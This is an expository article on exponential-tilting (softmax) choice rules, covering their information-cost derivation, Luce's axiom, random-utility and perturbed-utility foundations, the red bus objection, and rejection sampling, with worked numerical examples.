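# Softmax (exponential-tilting) choice rules and the beliefs about states they induce

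## What is an exponential-tilting choice rule?

An exponential-tilting choice rule is a formula for the probability that a decision maker takes each of several options. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each option's probability before its utility (a number for how good the option is) is considered. The rule multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the option's utility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Better options gain probability at the expense of worse ones, but every option that starts with a positive probability keeps one. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers use rules of this form.

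Suppose three options are worth 3, 1 and 0, and each has a base probability of one third. The exponentials of these values are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. The base probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and dividing each exponential by the sum gives choice probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The decision maker usually takes the best option but takes the worst about once in 24 choices.

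The same arithmetic gives a value for the choice as a whole. The average of the three exponentials, weighted by the base, is 7.93, and its logarithm, 2.071, is the log-sum-exp value of the choice. This lies between 1.333, the average worth of a blind pick, and 3, the worth of the best option. The options that this decision maker actually takes are worth 2.646 on average, which is 0.574 more than the log-sum-exp value. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the choice probabilities from the base, which measures how far the decision maker departs from picking blindly.

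In symbols, let q(a) be the base probability of option a and U(a) its utility. The rule has one parameter, the inverse temperature β, which the example set to 1. The tilted distribution t and the log-sum-exp value V are

t(a) = q(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(b) exp(βU(b)), summed over all options b

V = (1/β) log Z

with natural logarithms throughout. The parameter β governs how strongly utility moves the probabilities. Since the probabilities depend only on the product βU, doubling β has the same effect on them as doubling every utility, and a value of β means nothing until someone fixes the units of utility. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the probabilities alone and raises V by that constant.

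The choice depends on the base probabilities as well as on β. Suppose the decision maker habitually takes the worthless option, so that the base probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β still at 1, the tilted probabilities become 0.652, 0.088 and 0.260. The best option is now the most likely, but the decision maker still takes the worthless one about a quarter of the time, and the value of the choice falls from 2.071 to 1.125.

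With a uniform base, the rule is the softmax or logit rule. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, trace the function to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the word "softmax" mostly to John Bridle. They list "Boltzmann distribution", "Gibbs map" and "logit response function" among its other names, and warn that some authors use "softmax" for the log-sum-exp value, which is a single number rather than a set of probabilities.

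### What the rule maximises

Two quantities from information theory explain the missing 0.574. The entropy of a distribution p,

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

measures how spread out it is. It is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n options share the probability equally. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler, and also known as relative entropy),

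KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

measures how far p departs from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive whenever they differ. It is infinite if p gives probability to an option to which q gives none. It is also lopsided: in the three-option example the divergence of the tilted distribution from the uniform one is 0.574, while the divergence of the uniform one from the tilted one is 0.738. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

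Now imagine a decision maker who can adopt any choice probabilities p, but who pays for departing from the base at a rate of 1/β units of utility per nat. For positive β, the best this decision maker can do is

max over p of { Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(p, q) } = (1/β) log Σ q(a) exp(βU(a)),

and only the tilted distribution achieves it. The right-hand side is V. The rate 1/β is the information cost λ.

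The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms in the definition of t and rearranging gives, for every option that has some base probability,

U(a) = V + (1/β) log( t(a) / q(a) ).

Put this into the expression in braces, for any p whose divergence from q is finite. The utilities contribute V + (1/β) Σ p(a) log( t(a)/q(a) ), and the penalty subtracts (1/β) Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ). The q(a) terms cancel, and what remains is

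Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(p, q) = V − (1/β) KL(p, t).

Since KL(p, t) is never negative and is zero only when p equals t, the maximum is V and only t attains it. Any other p falls short of V by exactly (1/β) KL(p, t).

The three-option example confirms this. Always taking the best option gives an expected payoff of 3, with a penalty of log 3, or 1.099, for concentrating a uniform base on a single option. The net value is 1.901, which falls short of 2.071 by 0.170, the divergence of "always the best" from the tilted distribution. Choosing uniformly at random has no penalty but gives an expected payoff of only 1.333, a shortfall of 0.738. The tilted distribution has an expected payoff of 2.646 and a penalty of 0.574.

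Mathematicians call this result the Gibbs or the Donsker–Varadhan variational principle. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits it to a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan, but the idea is older. Austin (2017), in *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property*, gives essentially the proof above and attributes the principle to Gibbs, in the foundations of statistical physics, with rigorous treatments going back at least to Kullback and Sanov. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) takes a more mechanical route in a model of assistance to boundedly rational users. The penalised objective is strictly concave in p, so it has a single maximum, which we can find using a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to 1.

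One can also maximise expected utility subject to a limit on the divergence from the base, instead of penalising the divergence. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), an economics paper, starts from this version of the problem. The solution is again a tilted distribution, with β now set so that the divergence equals the limit. In the example, if the limit is 0.574 nats, the highest possible expected utility is 2.646, which is achieved by tilting with β = 1.

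### How the value responds to β and to the utilities

The table shows the three-option example, with its uniform base, at several settings of β.

| β | Option worth 3 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0 | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.110 |
| −1 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.750 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 2.071 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 2.461 |
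| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.890 |

As β grows without limit, V approaches the utility of the best option. For positive β, the sum Z is at most exp(β × max U) and at least that number times the base probability of the best option. V therefore lies between max U + (1/β) log q(best) and max U, and the gap closes as β rises. If the base gives the best option zero probability, V instead approaches the utility of the best option that the base allows. Near β = 0, log Z is approximately β times the base-weighted mean of U, so V approaches that mean. The next term in the expansion of V is β/2 times the variance of U under the base, so V is slightly above the mean for small positive β and slightly below it for small negative β. As β goes to minus infinity, V approaches the utility of the worst option.

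When β is negative, the variational identity still holds, but with a minimum in place of the maximum. Negative β favours bad options, which seems odd for someone's own choice, so it is usually read as describing a choice made by someone or something else. The web page *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, 2023) illustrates this with backgammon. A player controls their own moves (positive β), has no influence on the dice (zero β), and expects the opponent to move against them (negative β). The same formula therefore covers maximising, averaging, assuming the worst, and everything in between.

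The value has another convenient property. If the base stays fixed and the utility of one option rises slightly, V rises by the option's choice probability times the increase:

∂V/∂U(a) = (1/β) × βq(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z = t(a).

Raising the middle option from 1 to 1.01, for instance, raises V by about 0.0011, which is 0.114 times 0.01. The choice probabilities are the gradient of V, and Gao and Pavel base their analysis of learning in games on this fact. The formula assumes that the base stays fixed. If the change in utility also leads the decision maker to form new habits, the formula gives only the effect at the old habits.

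With a uniform base q over n options, KL(p, q) equals log n − H(p). Penalising divergence from the base at a rate of 1/β per nat is then equivalent to adding H(p)/β to the objective, up to a constant that doesn't depend on p. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) presents both forms and treats the uniform base as the special case in which the decision maker has no initial preferences.

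The constant does not affect the probabilities, but it changes the value. Gao and Pavel, like many writers on machine learning, leave the base out of the sum and define log-sum-exp as (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(a)). In the example this gives 3.170 instead of 2.071, a difference of log 3, and makes the choice worth more than its best option. The unweighted value always lies between max U and max U + (1/β) log n. Ten copies of an option worth 1 have a base-weighted value of exactly 1, but their unweighted value at β = 1 is 3.303, because it adds log 10 for the number of copies. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) presents an earlier economic model in which carrying out an intended choice takes effort. Mattsson and Weibull list this normalisation for the number of options as one of the differences between their approach and the usual random-utility approach.

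### Deliberation as movement away from the base

In the standard theory, a perfectly rational decision maker chooses the option with the highest expected utility and incurs no penalty for finding it. "Bounded rationality" covers many ways of relaxing these assumptions. Some theories require only that a choice be close to the best, others limit the programs that an agent can run, and others replace optimisation with simple rules of thumb. Here the phrase refers narrowly to a model in which a base distribution describes what the decision maker would do without thinking. Deliberation shifts probability away from this distribution, with a penalty of (1/β) times the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the base distribution.

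*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the fullest early defence of this reading. It starts with a piston that confines a single gas molecule to a fraction p of a box's volume. At constant temperature, this takes work proportional to −log p. Setting a coin to heads or turning a train to face north fixes information in the same sense, but the effort per unit of information differs, and 1/β represents that rate. The name "free energy" for expected utility minus information cost also comes from the physics.

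The argument also works without the gas. Ortega and Braun place three requirements on the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities to a smaller one. The cost must depend only on p, the probability of the smaller set given the larger. It must add up over successive steps, so that halving the possibilities twice has the same total cost as cutting them to a quarter at once. It must also be higher when p is lower. Only −(1/β) log p meets all three requirements.

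In *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, Ortega (2024) takes the one further step needed to reach the KL divergence. The cost of moving from one set of choice probabilities to another splits into an average of option-specific costs and a remainder, which is (1/β) KL(p, q). Ortega then replaces the option-specific costs with arbitrary numbers, flips the sign, and calls the result utility, which gives the objective in the variational identity. The resulting "entropy tax" is unavoidable only if one grants the three requirements and agrees to put utility and effort on one scale, so Ortega's description of it as unavoidable is too strong.

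The first requirement is the most doubtful, because in practice the cost of eliminating options depends on the procedure as well as on the probabilities. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) gives the example of looking for an item in a list. Checking entries one by one takes far more steps than repeatedly halving a sorted list, though both find the same item. The paper accepts a wide family of cost functions and offers the KL version as a possible baseline when nothing is known about the process. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) likewise treats KL as one penalty among several, each with its own choice rule. Even within the KL account, a single β has to represent every limit on time, memory and attention. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues,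 2015) calls this its central assumption.

The account does not describe how people deliberate. They do not compute KL divergences and solve the penalised problem, because that problem is harder than the original one of finding the best option. A person who had to weigh the effort of thinking would also have to weigh the effort of that weighing, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the decision maker cannot see the constraint and just looks for the best option until the resources run out. An observer who watches many such choices can assign probabilities to them, and to the observer the decision maker appears to have traded utility against information.

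Ortega and colleagues point out that for any pattern of behaviour, one can construct an objective that the pattern maximises. So the variational identity, which shows that tilted choices maximise an objective, is no reason to believe that people or machines make tilted choices. The model makes a testable prediction only when β and the base are held fixed as the utilities change. The odds of one option against another must then equal their base odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in utility). This form also affects what happens when options join or leave the menu, and it can arise from random noise in the utilities with no deliberation cost.

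### A sure option and a risky one

So far every option has had a known utility, but in most choices of interest some utilities are unknown. For example, suppose a decision maker chooses between a sure option and a risky one. The sure option has utility 1 whatever happens. The risky option has utility 3 if an unknown state of the world is good and 0 if it is bad, and the prior probability of the good state is 0.3.

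| | Good state (prior 0.3) | Bad state (prior 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 3 | 0 |

The payoffs, in units of utility, are the same 3, 1 and 0 as in the opening example, but the decision maker no longer chooses among all three, because chance determines whether the risky option yields 3 or 0. The tilting formula requires one utility per option, but the risky option has two possible utilities. Averaging the payoffs and then taking the exponential gives a different answer from averaging the exponentials, and the two procedures correspond to different assumptions about what the decision maker knows and controls.

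## Why exponential weights and not some other smooth rule?

Many formulas favour better options without always picking the best. A decision maker could choose in proportion to utility, which gives the options worth 3, 1 and 0 probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Another rule is to add bell-shaped noise to each utility and choose the option with the largest total. Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have arrived at exponential weights by several different arguments, whose assumptions overlap a good deal.

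### Luce's axiom

In a 1959 monograph, Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. Suppose someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when only those two are on offer. Adding milk to the menu may lower both probabilities, but tea must remain twice as likely as coffee. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. If no probability is zero, IIA holds exactly when every option has a fixed positive weight v and the choice probabilities are proportional to the weights:

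P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b), summed over the options on the menu.

Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice* that, once the utility scale is given, IIA allows the weight to be any fixed function of utility. Exponential weights require the further assumption that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their utilities. Choosing in proportion to utility violates this assumption. It gives odds of 3 to 1 between options worth 3 and 1, but if both options improve by 1, the odds become 4 to 2 even though the difference is still 2.

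With the further assumption in place, let ψ(d) be the odds of one option over another that is worse by d. Take three options, where a is better than b by d₁ and b is better than c by d₂. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

This is a form of Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that ψ(2d) = ψ(d)², ψ(3d) = ψ(d)³, and so on. Likewise, ψ(d/2) is the square root of ψ(d), and other fractions of d work the same way. Once we know the odds for a gap of 1, we know them for every rational gap. If better options are always more likely, ψ increases with d, so its values at rational gaps determine its values at all other gaps. The only solution is ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. In the three-option example, the odds are 2.72 for the gap of 1 and 7.39 for the gap of 2, and their product, 20.09, is the odds for the gap of 3.

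The argument needs a third option, because with only two there is no product of odds to check and many functions of the utility difference would work. Suppose the probability of choosing the better of two options is Φ(d), where d is the utility difference and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A difference of 1 then gives odds of 5.3, and a difference of 2 gives odds of 43. But on a menu of three options spaced 1 apart, IIA requires the odds of the best over the worst to be 5.3 squared, which is about 28, not 43.

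A rule with a non-uniform base q also satisfies Luce's axiom, but only if the ratio of any two base probabilities stays the same when the menu changes. We can then take v(a) = q(a) exp(βU(a)).

### Noise in the utilities

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different model, in which each option has a true value, but a person perceives it with random noise and picks whichever option seems best at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. If it instead has a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−βx)), the model produces the softmax rule exactly.

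Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley and gives a short proof. A Gumbel variable is −(1/β) log Y, where Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1. The person chooses the option with the largest value of U(a) − (1/β) log Y(a), which is the option with the smallest value of Y(a) exp(−βU(a)). That value is also an exponential waiting time, with rate exp(βU(a)). The probability that an option has the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For options worth 3, 1 and 0, with β = 1, the rates are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so the person chooses the first option with probability 0.844.

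The log-sum-exp also reappears in the average value of the winning option, noise included, which is (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(a)) plus a constant of 0.577/β. This version of the value omits the base from the sum.

Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that, for choices between two options, a model with independent noise agrees with Luce's axiom if and only if the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise has this property, but Yellott shows that other distributions do too. With three or more options, only the Gumbel distribution agrees with the axiom, provided that the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution.

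The proof compares two noise distributions that give identical choice probabilities on every menu of up to three options. As the utilities vary, those probabilities determine the joint distribution of the differences between the noise terms, so this joint distribution must be the same in both cases. Yellott writes this condition in terms of characteristic functions, which encode whole distributions. The ratio h of the two characteristic functions is well defined because the characteristic function of the Gumbel distribution is never zero. After a change of scale, h must satisfy h(s)h(t) = h(s + t), which is Cauchy's equation again. The only admissible solutions shift the whole distribution, and shifting every option's noise by the same amount doesn't change which option has the largest sum of utility and noise.

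Yellott also replaces IIA with a weaker condition. It seems reasonable that someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk should be as likely to end up with coffee when offered k identical servings of each as when offered one. If the noise is independent and identically distributed with cumulative distribution F, the noise on the best of k servings of coffee has distribution F^k. The choice probabilities stay the same for every k only if F^k is F shifted by a constant, and only the Gumbel distribution has that property. IIA then follows from the weaker condition.

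The same calculation suggests that Gumbel noise might come from taking the largest of many independent random quantities. The Gumbel distribution is one of three possible limits for such a maximum, whereas the normal distribution arises from sums. Thurstone chose the normal because statisticians used it everywhere, and left it to experiments to test that choice. Experiments on pairs are a poor test because the two models make almost identical predictions for pairs, as Luce had already found by tabulating them.

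### Penalties on concentrated choice

The first derivation in the opening section involved no noise. The decision maker maximised expected utility minus a KL penalty, which is equivalent to rewarding entropy when the base is uniform. But other functions also encourage people to spread their choices, so why should the reward be entropy?

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a whole family of such rules. The decision maker picks probabilities p to maximise

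Σ [ U(a)p(a) − c(p(a)) ],

where c is a strictly convex function, the same for every option and every menu. They call this additive perturbed utility. The penalty may represent the effort needed to avoid mistakes. It may also represent caution. In that reading people are unsure of their own tastes and act as if an adversary will attach the largest bonus to whatever they are least likely to pick, so they hedge by spreading their choices.

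At the optimum, U(a) plus some number that depends only on the menu equals the slope c′(p(a)), for every option with positive probability. Subtracting this condition for one option from the same condition for another gives

c′(p(a)) − c′(p(b)) = U(a) − U(b)

on every menu that contains both. Now impose IIA. When the menu changes, the probabilities of a and b must both change by the same factor. The difference in slopes must survive this rescaling, whatever the factor and whatever the two probabilities. Only a logarithm behaves like that, so c′(p) is (1/β) log p plus a constant, and c(p) is (1/β) p log p plus terms that do not affect the choice. The sum of p log p is minus the entropy. The argument needs a set of options rich enough to produce every combination of probabilities.

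Without IIA, other penalties are possible, such as −log p. Suppose one option is worth 1 and n options are worth 0. With n = 1, this penalty makes the better option's probability 0.618, so its odds over its rival are 1.62. The odds over each rival fall to 1.41 with n = 2 and 1.10 with n = 10, whereas under the softmax rule with β = 1 they are 2.72 for every n. Fudenberg and colleagues motivate this sort of pattern by limited attention, since a person may take less care over the relative chances of two options when neither is likely to be chosen. That is about as natural an account of bounded rationality as the one behind the KL penalty, but it gives a different rule.

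A quadratic penalty behaves differently again. With c(p) = 1.5p², the options worth 3, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.833, 0.167 and exactly 0. The slope of p log p falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so under an entropy reward the first sliver of probability is always worth giving. The slope of p² at zero is just 0, and a poor enough option gets nothing. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting rule sparsemax. It belongs to a family built on the Tsallis entropies,

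H_k(p) = (1 − Σ p(a)^k) / (k − 1),

which approach ordinary (Shannon) entropy as k approaches 1 and give sparsemax at k = 2. Adding an option worth 2 to the example changes the four probabilities to 0.667 for the option worth 3, 0.333 for the newcomer, and 0 for the other two. The odds of the best option over the one worth 1 were 5 to 1 and have become infinite.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) measures such violations across the Tsallis family. The test fixes the utilities of two options at 1 and 0, draws the utilities of the others at random 500 times, and records how much the log-odds between the fixed pair vary. The log-odds stay constant only for Shannon entropy.

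Zero probabilities may not be a fault. In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan observes that data on purchases, homicide rates and trade flows almost always include options that nobody chose, and studies extensions of Luce's rule that allow for them. The standard defence of requiring positive probabilities, which goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden, is that no finite set of data can distinguish a zero probability from a very small one. That is true, but the same data also cannot show that the probability was positive. The difference matters when designing an agent, because a softmax agent eventually takes every available action, including those its designer would want it never to take.

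### Chance and choice

The value of a choice poses a problem for expected utility theory that the probabilities do not. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard version of the theory, a lottery is worth the weighted average of its prizes. This follows from their independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses a preference between them. If we treat a randomised choice as a lottery, the softmax choice among options worth 3, 1 and 0 is worth 2.646. The log-sum-exp value without the base is 3.170. The excess, 0.524, is the entropy of the choice probabilities, and the independence axiom rules out adding it to the lottery's value.

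Pitis resolves the conflict by separating two kinds of randomness: chance, where the world determines the outcome, and choice, where the agent does. Averaging is right for chance, but an agent making a choice has the ability to do otherwise, which a lottery does not provide. In the example, the state is a matter of chance, so the risky option, which pays 3 with probability 0.3, counts as its average, 0.9. The agent then chooses between that and the sure option, which pays 1. With β = 1 it takes the sure option with probability 0.525, and the choice is worth 1.644. If a coin with the same odds made the selection instead, the result would be worth 0.952. Pitis interprets the difference of 0.692 as an option premium, the value to the agent of being the one who decides.

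The formal argument assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only for plans without any randomisation by the agent, along with consistency over time. For choices it adds two pairs of axioms:

- IIA for probabilities: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their utilities.
- IIA for values ("Value IIA"): the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
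- Monotonicity for probabilities: a better action is more likely.
- Monotonicity for values: improving an action never makes the menu worth less.

With at least three actions, these conditions hold together if and only if the agent uses the softmax rule and values the menu at (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(a)). Using this value at every step of a sequence of decisions gives the soft Bellman equation.

The probabilities come from Luce's argument. The new part concerns the value. Let f(p) be the loss from removing an action that has probability p. A menu of two actions is worth U(1) + f(p₂), if we start with action 1 and add action 2, or U(2) + f(p₁), if we start with the other. Setting these equal and using the softmax odds gives

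f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/β) log( p / (1 − p) ).

One solution is f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p), but adding any function h with h(p) = h(1 − p) gives another. A third action rules out any nonzero h, because adding actions 2 and 3 must give the same value in either order. Pitis shows that if h had a positive maximum at some p, it would have to take the same value at p(1 − p), and so on at ever smaller probabilities approaching zero, where h is zero. The same reasoning rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere. Building up a menu one action at a time then gives the log-sum-exp. In the three-option example, removing the best option cuts the value from 3.170 to 1.313, a loss of 1.857, which equals −log(1 − 0.844) up to rounding.

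Almost everything new here depends on Value IIA. Without it, an agent could use softmax probabilities but value the menu differently, for instance at the plain average, or at the base-weighted value from the opening section with a base that is uniform over whatever is on the menu. Pitis lists the second combination, which machine-learning researchers call mellowmax, as one that satisfies IIA for probabilities but violates it for values. Identical options show why. If every option on the menu is a copy of the same one, removing a copy leaves the base-weighted value unchanged, whether there are ten copies or three. But each copy has a probability of one tenth in the larger menu and one third in the smaller, so an option's probability is not a function of the loss in value from removing it.

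Under Value IIA, by contrast, adding an identical second option to a one-option menu raises the menu's value by log 2, or 0.693, at β = 1. The premium for choosing between the sure and risky options, whose values differ by only 0.1, was almost as large. It is hard to see why a choice between two identical cups of coffee should be worth anything, let alone several times the difference in value between two distinct options. Choice frequencies cannot settle the matter because, as Fudenberg and colleagues note, data on choices from given menus do not reveal whether someone would prefer a larger or smaller menu.

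Pitis acknowledges how much the result depends on the axiom and offers two substitutes: the property from the opening section that the choice probabilities are the gradient of the value, and the additive form of Fudenberg and colleagues. Given the remaining assumptions, each is equivalent to the axiom, so the substitutes are easier to recognise but no weaker. Pitis also grants that the theorem replaces the question "why softmax?" with "why these two forms of IIA?", and that the axioms take the value of choosing as a premise.

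### Thompson sampling and the red bus

IIA is more than a minimal consistency requirement, because some reasonable rules violate it. One is Thompson sampling, which is used when an agent is uncertain how good its options are. The agent draws one plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw.

Pitis gives a small example. Option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with equal probabilities and independently. Of the four equally likely pairs of values, a wins three, and b wins only when it is worth 4 and a is worth 2. The odds of a over b are 3 to 1. Now add option c, which is certainly worth 3. It wins only when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, a case that a won before. So a now wins two cases, b wins one and c wins one, and the odds of a over b have fallen to 2 to 1. Option c beats a's low value but not b's high one, so this change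 in the odds doesn't look like a mistake.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In its popular form, a commuter likes the train and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then introduces a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under IIA the train and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the blue bus must match the red one, so each gets one third and the commuter now takes a bus two thirds of the time. Most people would expect the train to keep its half and the buses to share the rest, which would change the odds of train over red bus from 1 to 2. The distortion grows with the number of copies. Pitis describes a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Together, the paraphrases get about 91 per cent of the probability.

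Any rule that depends only on utilities, and gives options with equal utility the same probability, must give each of the three vehicles one third, whether or not it satisfies IIA. Independent normal noise and the quadratic penalty therefore give the same answer as exponential weights. To get the intuitive answer, a rule must also take into account the similarity between the two buses.

The nested logit model, which McFadden developed in the 1970s, supplies this information. The modeller sorts the options into groups, or nests, and gives nest k its own inverse temperature β_k. Within a nest, the softmax rule applies. The worth of the whole nest is its log-sum-exp,

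W_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k U(a)), summed over the options in the nest,

and the decision maker picks nest k with probability proportional to exp(μW_k), where μ governs substitution between nests.

Suppose each vehicle is worth 1. The bus nest is then worth 1 + (log 2)/β_k, so the odds of going by bus rather than train are 2^(μ/β_k). If μ equals β_k, the odds are 2, as in ordinary softmax. If μ is half of β_k, the odds are 1.41, so the train is chosen with probability 0.414 and each bus with probability 0.293. As μ/β_k approaches zero, the odds approach 1 and the train's probability approaches one half. In terms of noise, the two buses share most of their random component, so whatever makes one attractive usually makes the other attractive too.

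Nesting repairs the example, but the modeller has to choose the nests. This is easy for buses and trains. It is harder for restaurants, which resemble one another in cuisine, price and location, because grouping them by one feature can separate restaurants that share another. A non-uniform base also repairs the example. If each bus has a base weight of a quarter and the train has a half, tilting gives the intuitive answer directly. But the red bus's base probability relative to the train's then changes with the menu, and the modeller still has to recognise which options are similar in order to set the base. The derivation from information costs has its own treatment of duplicates.

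Much of the theoretical work on random choice since Luce has tried to repair such faults, as He and Natenzon (2024) note. IIA can still be defended where the options are truly distinct. A designer can then add or remove actions without recalibrating the odds among the rest, and can test the assumption by checking whether the log-odds of two fixed actions change when other actions are added or removed.

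### Does the agreement count as evidence?

Pitis regards the convergence of so many derivations as evidence of the rule's structural importance, but also notes that several of them share the assumption of IIA, which weakens that evidence. Luce assumed IIA, Yellott's uniqueness theorem assumes it within the class of independent noise models, Fudenberg and colleagues assume it within the class of additive penalties, and Pitis assumes it twice. Together, these theorems show that IIA allows only one rule in several families of models that otherwise have little in common. But if IIA is wrong for some decision, none of them justifies the rule there, and further proofs from IIA give someone who doubts it no more reason to accept the rule.

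A better test is to derive the exponential rule without IIA, as Sandomirskiy and colleagues do. Their main assumption concerns unrelated decisions whose payoffs add, such as which soap and which milk to buy. They assume that a person makes the two choices independently, and chooses the soap with the same probabilities whether or not an analyst includes the milk in the model. They also assume that options with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen, which makes options with equal payoffs equally likely, and that small changes in payoffs have small effects on the choice probabilities.

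In the three-option example, the proof combines the choice among 3, 1 and 0 with two unrelated choices, each between options worth 1 and 0. Taking the 3 and then two zeros gives a total of 3. Taking the 1 and then two ones also gives 3, so the two combinations must be equally likely. By independence, the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts. So if r is the odds of 1 over 0 in each unrelated choice, the odds of 3 over 1 must be r². The same argument with three unrelated choices gives odds of r³ for 3 over 0. Setting r = exp(β) gives the softmax rule.

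Normal noise fails this test because an analyst would have to know about one decision to predict the other. If each option gets independent standard normal noise, a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 with probability 0.76. If the person makes two such decisions at once, as a single choice among four combinations, each with independent noise of the same kind, the probability of getting the first one right rises to 0.792.

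The independence requirement is demanding, since people who choose their soap with care probably choose their milk with care too. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore also study a weaker version that lets the choices be correlated. This version yields a mixture of softmax rules with different values of β, as if the person's level of care varied at random. Such a mixture generally violates IIA, but it still restricts behaviour. If options pay 0, 2 and 7 and someone picks the worst 5 per cent of the time, they must pick the best at least 83.8 per cent of the time, which is the share a single softmax rule would give it.

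Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, also avoid stating IIA. They infer utility from behaviour by assuming that more probable events are more desirable. They also require the utility of two events together to equal the utility of the first plus that of the second given the first, up to a constant. Since probabilities multiply where utilities add, utility must be a linear function of log probability, which makes probability exponential in utility. The argument is valid, but its first assumption comes close to defining utility as whatever makes behaviour look purposeful, so it gives little reason to expect exponential weights from an agent whose utilities we know independently.

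These arguments add support for exponential weights, because one can accept their premises without having thought about IIA. They are still open to the red bus objection. Sandomirskiy and colleagues make options with equal payoffs equally likely, and Yellott's coffee-cup argument gives every cup its own independent noise, so both give the train a probability of one third when the other options are equally good red and blue buses.

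All the derivations rely on Cauchy's equation or its logarithmic counterpart. Differences in utility add up along a chain of options, while odds multiply. Payoffs from unrelated decisions add up, while the probabilities of independent choices multiply. The opening section's requirement that the cost of narrowing down possibilities add up over successive steps has the same form, with the logarithm in place of the exponential. Exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products, so any theory that requires this conversion leads to them. This explains why the derivations agree, without any appeal to how people or machines actually choose. It also explains why none of them fixes β, since exp(βd) turns sums into products for every positive β.

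## How can a decision maker who only draws samples end up with this rule?

Computing the tilted probabilities takes more work than finding the best option, but a decision maker can choose an option without computing them. Suppose the decision maker can draw options from the base distribution, as they come to mind, and work out the utility of each. Several simple procedures then produce the tilted rule, or something near it, often from a handful of draws.

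### Rejection sampling

Let U* be the highest utility on the menu. The decision maker draws an option a from the base and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)). They keep drawing until they accept an option. With β = 1 and a uniform base over the options worth 3, 1 and 0, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.135 and 0.050.

On any one draw, the probability of drawing option a and then accepting it is q(a) exp(β(U(a) − U*)). The factor exp(−βU*) is the same for every option, so the accepted option has a probability proportional to q(a) exp(βU(a)). That is the tilted rule, with no approximation. Summing over the options gives the chance that a draw succeeds, Z / exp(βU*), and the average number of draws is its reciprocal:

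average number of draws = exp(βU*) / Z.

In the example, the average number of draws is 20.09 / 7.93, or 2.53, but an unlucky decision maker may need more. To keep the risk of accepting nothing below δ, Ortega and colleagues give the number of draws as log δ / log(1 − Z/exp(βU*)), rounded up. For a risk of 1 per cent, the decision maker needs ten draws. They liken the procedure to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Each candidate passes or fails without reference to the others, so the decision maker can check many of them in parallel.

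This means β can be interpreted as a budget of samples. The average number of draws is 1 when β = 0, 2.53 when β = 1 and 2.94 when β = 2, and it approaches 3 as β grows. This limit is one over the base probability of the best option, which is the average number of draws it takes for that option to turn up. With the habitual base of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 from the opening section, the average is 6.52 draws at β = 1 and the limit is 10. The number of draws needed for a given β therefore depends on the base and the utilities, and a decision maker whose habits favor better options can reach a higher β with the same average number of draws.

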